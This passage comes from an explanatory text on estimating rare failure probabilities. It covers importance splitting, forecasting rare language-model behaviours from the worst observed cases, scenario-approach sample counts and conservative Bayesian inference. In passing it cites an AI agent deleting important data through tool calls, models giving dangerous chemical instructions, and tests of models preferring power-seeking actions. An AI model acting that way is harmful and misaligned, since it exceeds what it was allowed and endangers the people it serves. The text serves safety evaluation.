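This takes 4,000 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 19% of the estimate. Random testing would need nearly 280,000 episodes to reach the same precision. Runs that share a saved state are correlated, so the real reduction in runs is smaller.

The levels come from a score that should rise with the chance of a violation. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the levels are. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes systems whose rare failures depend on unlikely timing, which earlier methods of choosing the score do not account for. If the robot collides mainly when its camera freezes for two seconds, distance is a poor score, because a robot 3 meters away with a frozen camera is in more danger than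 one at 50 centimeters with a working camera. Splitting makes up for the missing episodes by assuming that near misses lead to the violations that matter, so with this score it would use most of its runs on close but harmless passes.

Some violations have no obvious near misses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly finished run ends in a violation. But at the start of the run, that probability is p, so anyone who could compute the score would already know p.

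### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test with no violations may still show that some situations came closer to a violation than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such differences to predict how a language model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale motivated by extreme value theory, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

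On this scale, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. The tester would probably never see a bad answer in the smaller tests, but the worst query in the largest group is forecast to produce one a tenth of the time.

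Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with up to 90,000 real ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

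Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would succeed more than half the time. A third set of experiments used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, and varied the instructions that set the model's role. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 for questions on which the model had never preferred the bad action in the smaller test, where forecasts are most useful.

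The method assumes that the ten worst cases follow the same pattern as the much worse, unseen ones. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, but real attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for future work, so a developer can use a forecast to decide what to investigate but not as an upper confidence bound.

### The scenario approach at very low tolerances

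The standard scenario approach also needs many samples at very low tolerances. With one decision variable, a tolerance of 0.1% and 99% confidence, its simple 2009 formula requires 11,211 samples. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 1,359 by solving an easier problem and adding a safety margin. Part of this reduction requires no new assumptions, since the exact binomial formula needs only 4,603 samples.

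In the braking-distance example, the engineer would draw 1,359 samples, take the longest distance that any of them required, and multiply it by a scaling factor s of 1.2. The number of samples comes from the simple formula with a looser tolerance:

δ^(1/s^α), which is 0.83% for δ = 0.1%, s = 1.2 and α = 2.

The tail index α describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. It is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential one.

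This method replaces the rare extreme samples with an assumption that the tail has a known shape. Suppose the engineer assumes α = 2 but the required distances follow an exponential distribution. A braking distance that is too short in 0.83% of episodes would still be too short in 0.32% after the 20% increase, about three times the tolerance. Even with the correct α, the theorem guarantees only that the violation probability falls about as fast as the tolerance when the tolerance approaches zero. If the distances follow the positive half of a normal distribution, for which α = 2 is correct, the same calculation gives 0.15% instead of 0.1%. In this example, the simple formula requires enough extra samples to cover the difference.

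Choi and colleagues tested the method on an investment problem, a structural design problem and a mathematical benchmark, with tolerances of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The estimated violation probabilities were below the tolerance in all three problems, but the solutions were slightly more cautious. On the mathematical benchmark at 0.001%, the standard approach found no solution in 100 attempts, while the new method succeeded in all 100. Both methods have the same convexity condition.

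Their tail condition does not cover power laws, under which extreme values are much more common. Blanchet and colleagues developed a method for that case, which uses knowledge of where violations can occur to draw samples only from a region that contains every possible violation. For a problem with 15 variables and a tolerance of 0.1%, it used about 2,000 samples instead of more than 200,000.

### Counting prior evidence cautiously

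Engineers usually have some evidence before testing starts, such as a proof about the braking system or the record of an earlier model. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution for p, and few people could defend every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and other software reliability researchers developed, requires only one or two statements about p. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favorable result.

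Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the warehouse robot's violation probability is at most 0.001%, and the tolerance is 0.01%. The least favorable prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 0.001% and the other 10% just above the tolerance, where a violation-free test is most likely to mislead. After n clean episodes, the confidence that p is within the tolerance is at least

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

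This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean episodes, compared with 29,956 for the counting rule. It takes fewer episodes because the assessor starts at 90%, so the result is no more reliable than the evidence for that figure. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 32,700 episodes, more than the counting rule requires.

The aircraft target is one failure in a billion hours. Being 90% confident before testing that the actual rate is ten times lower reduces the required test from three billion hours to about 830 million, which would still take a single system about 95,000 years.
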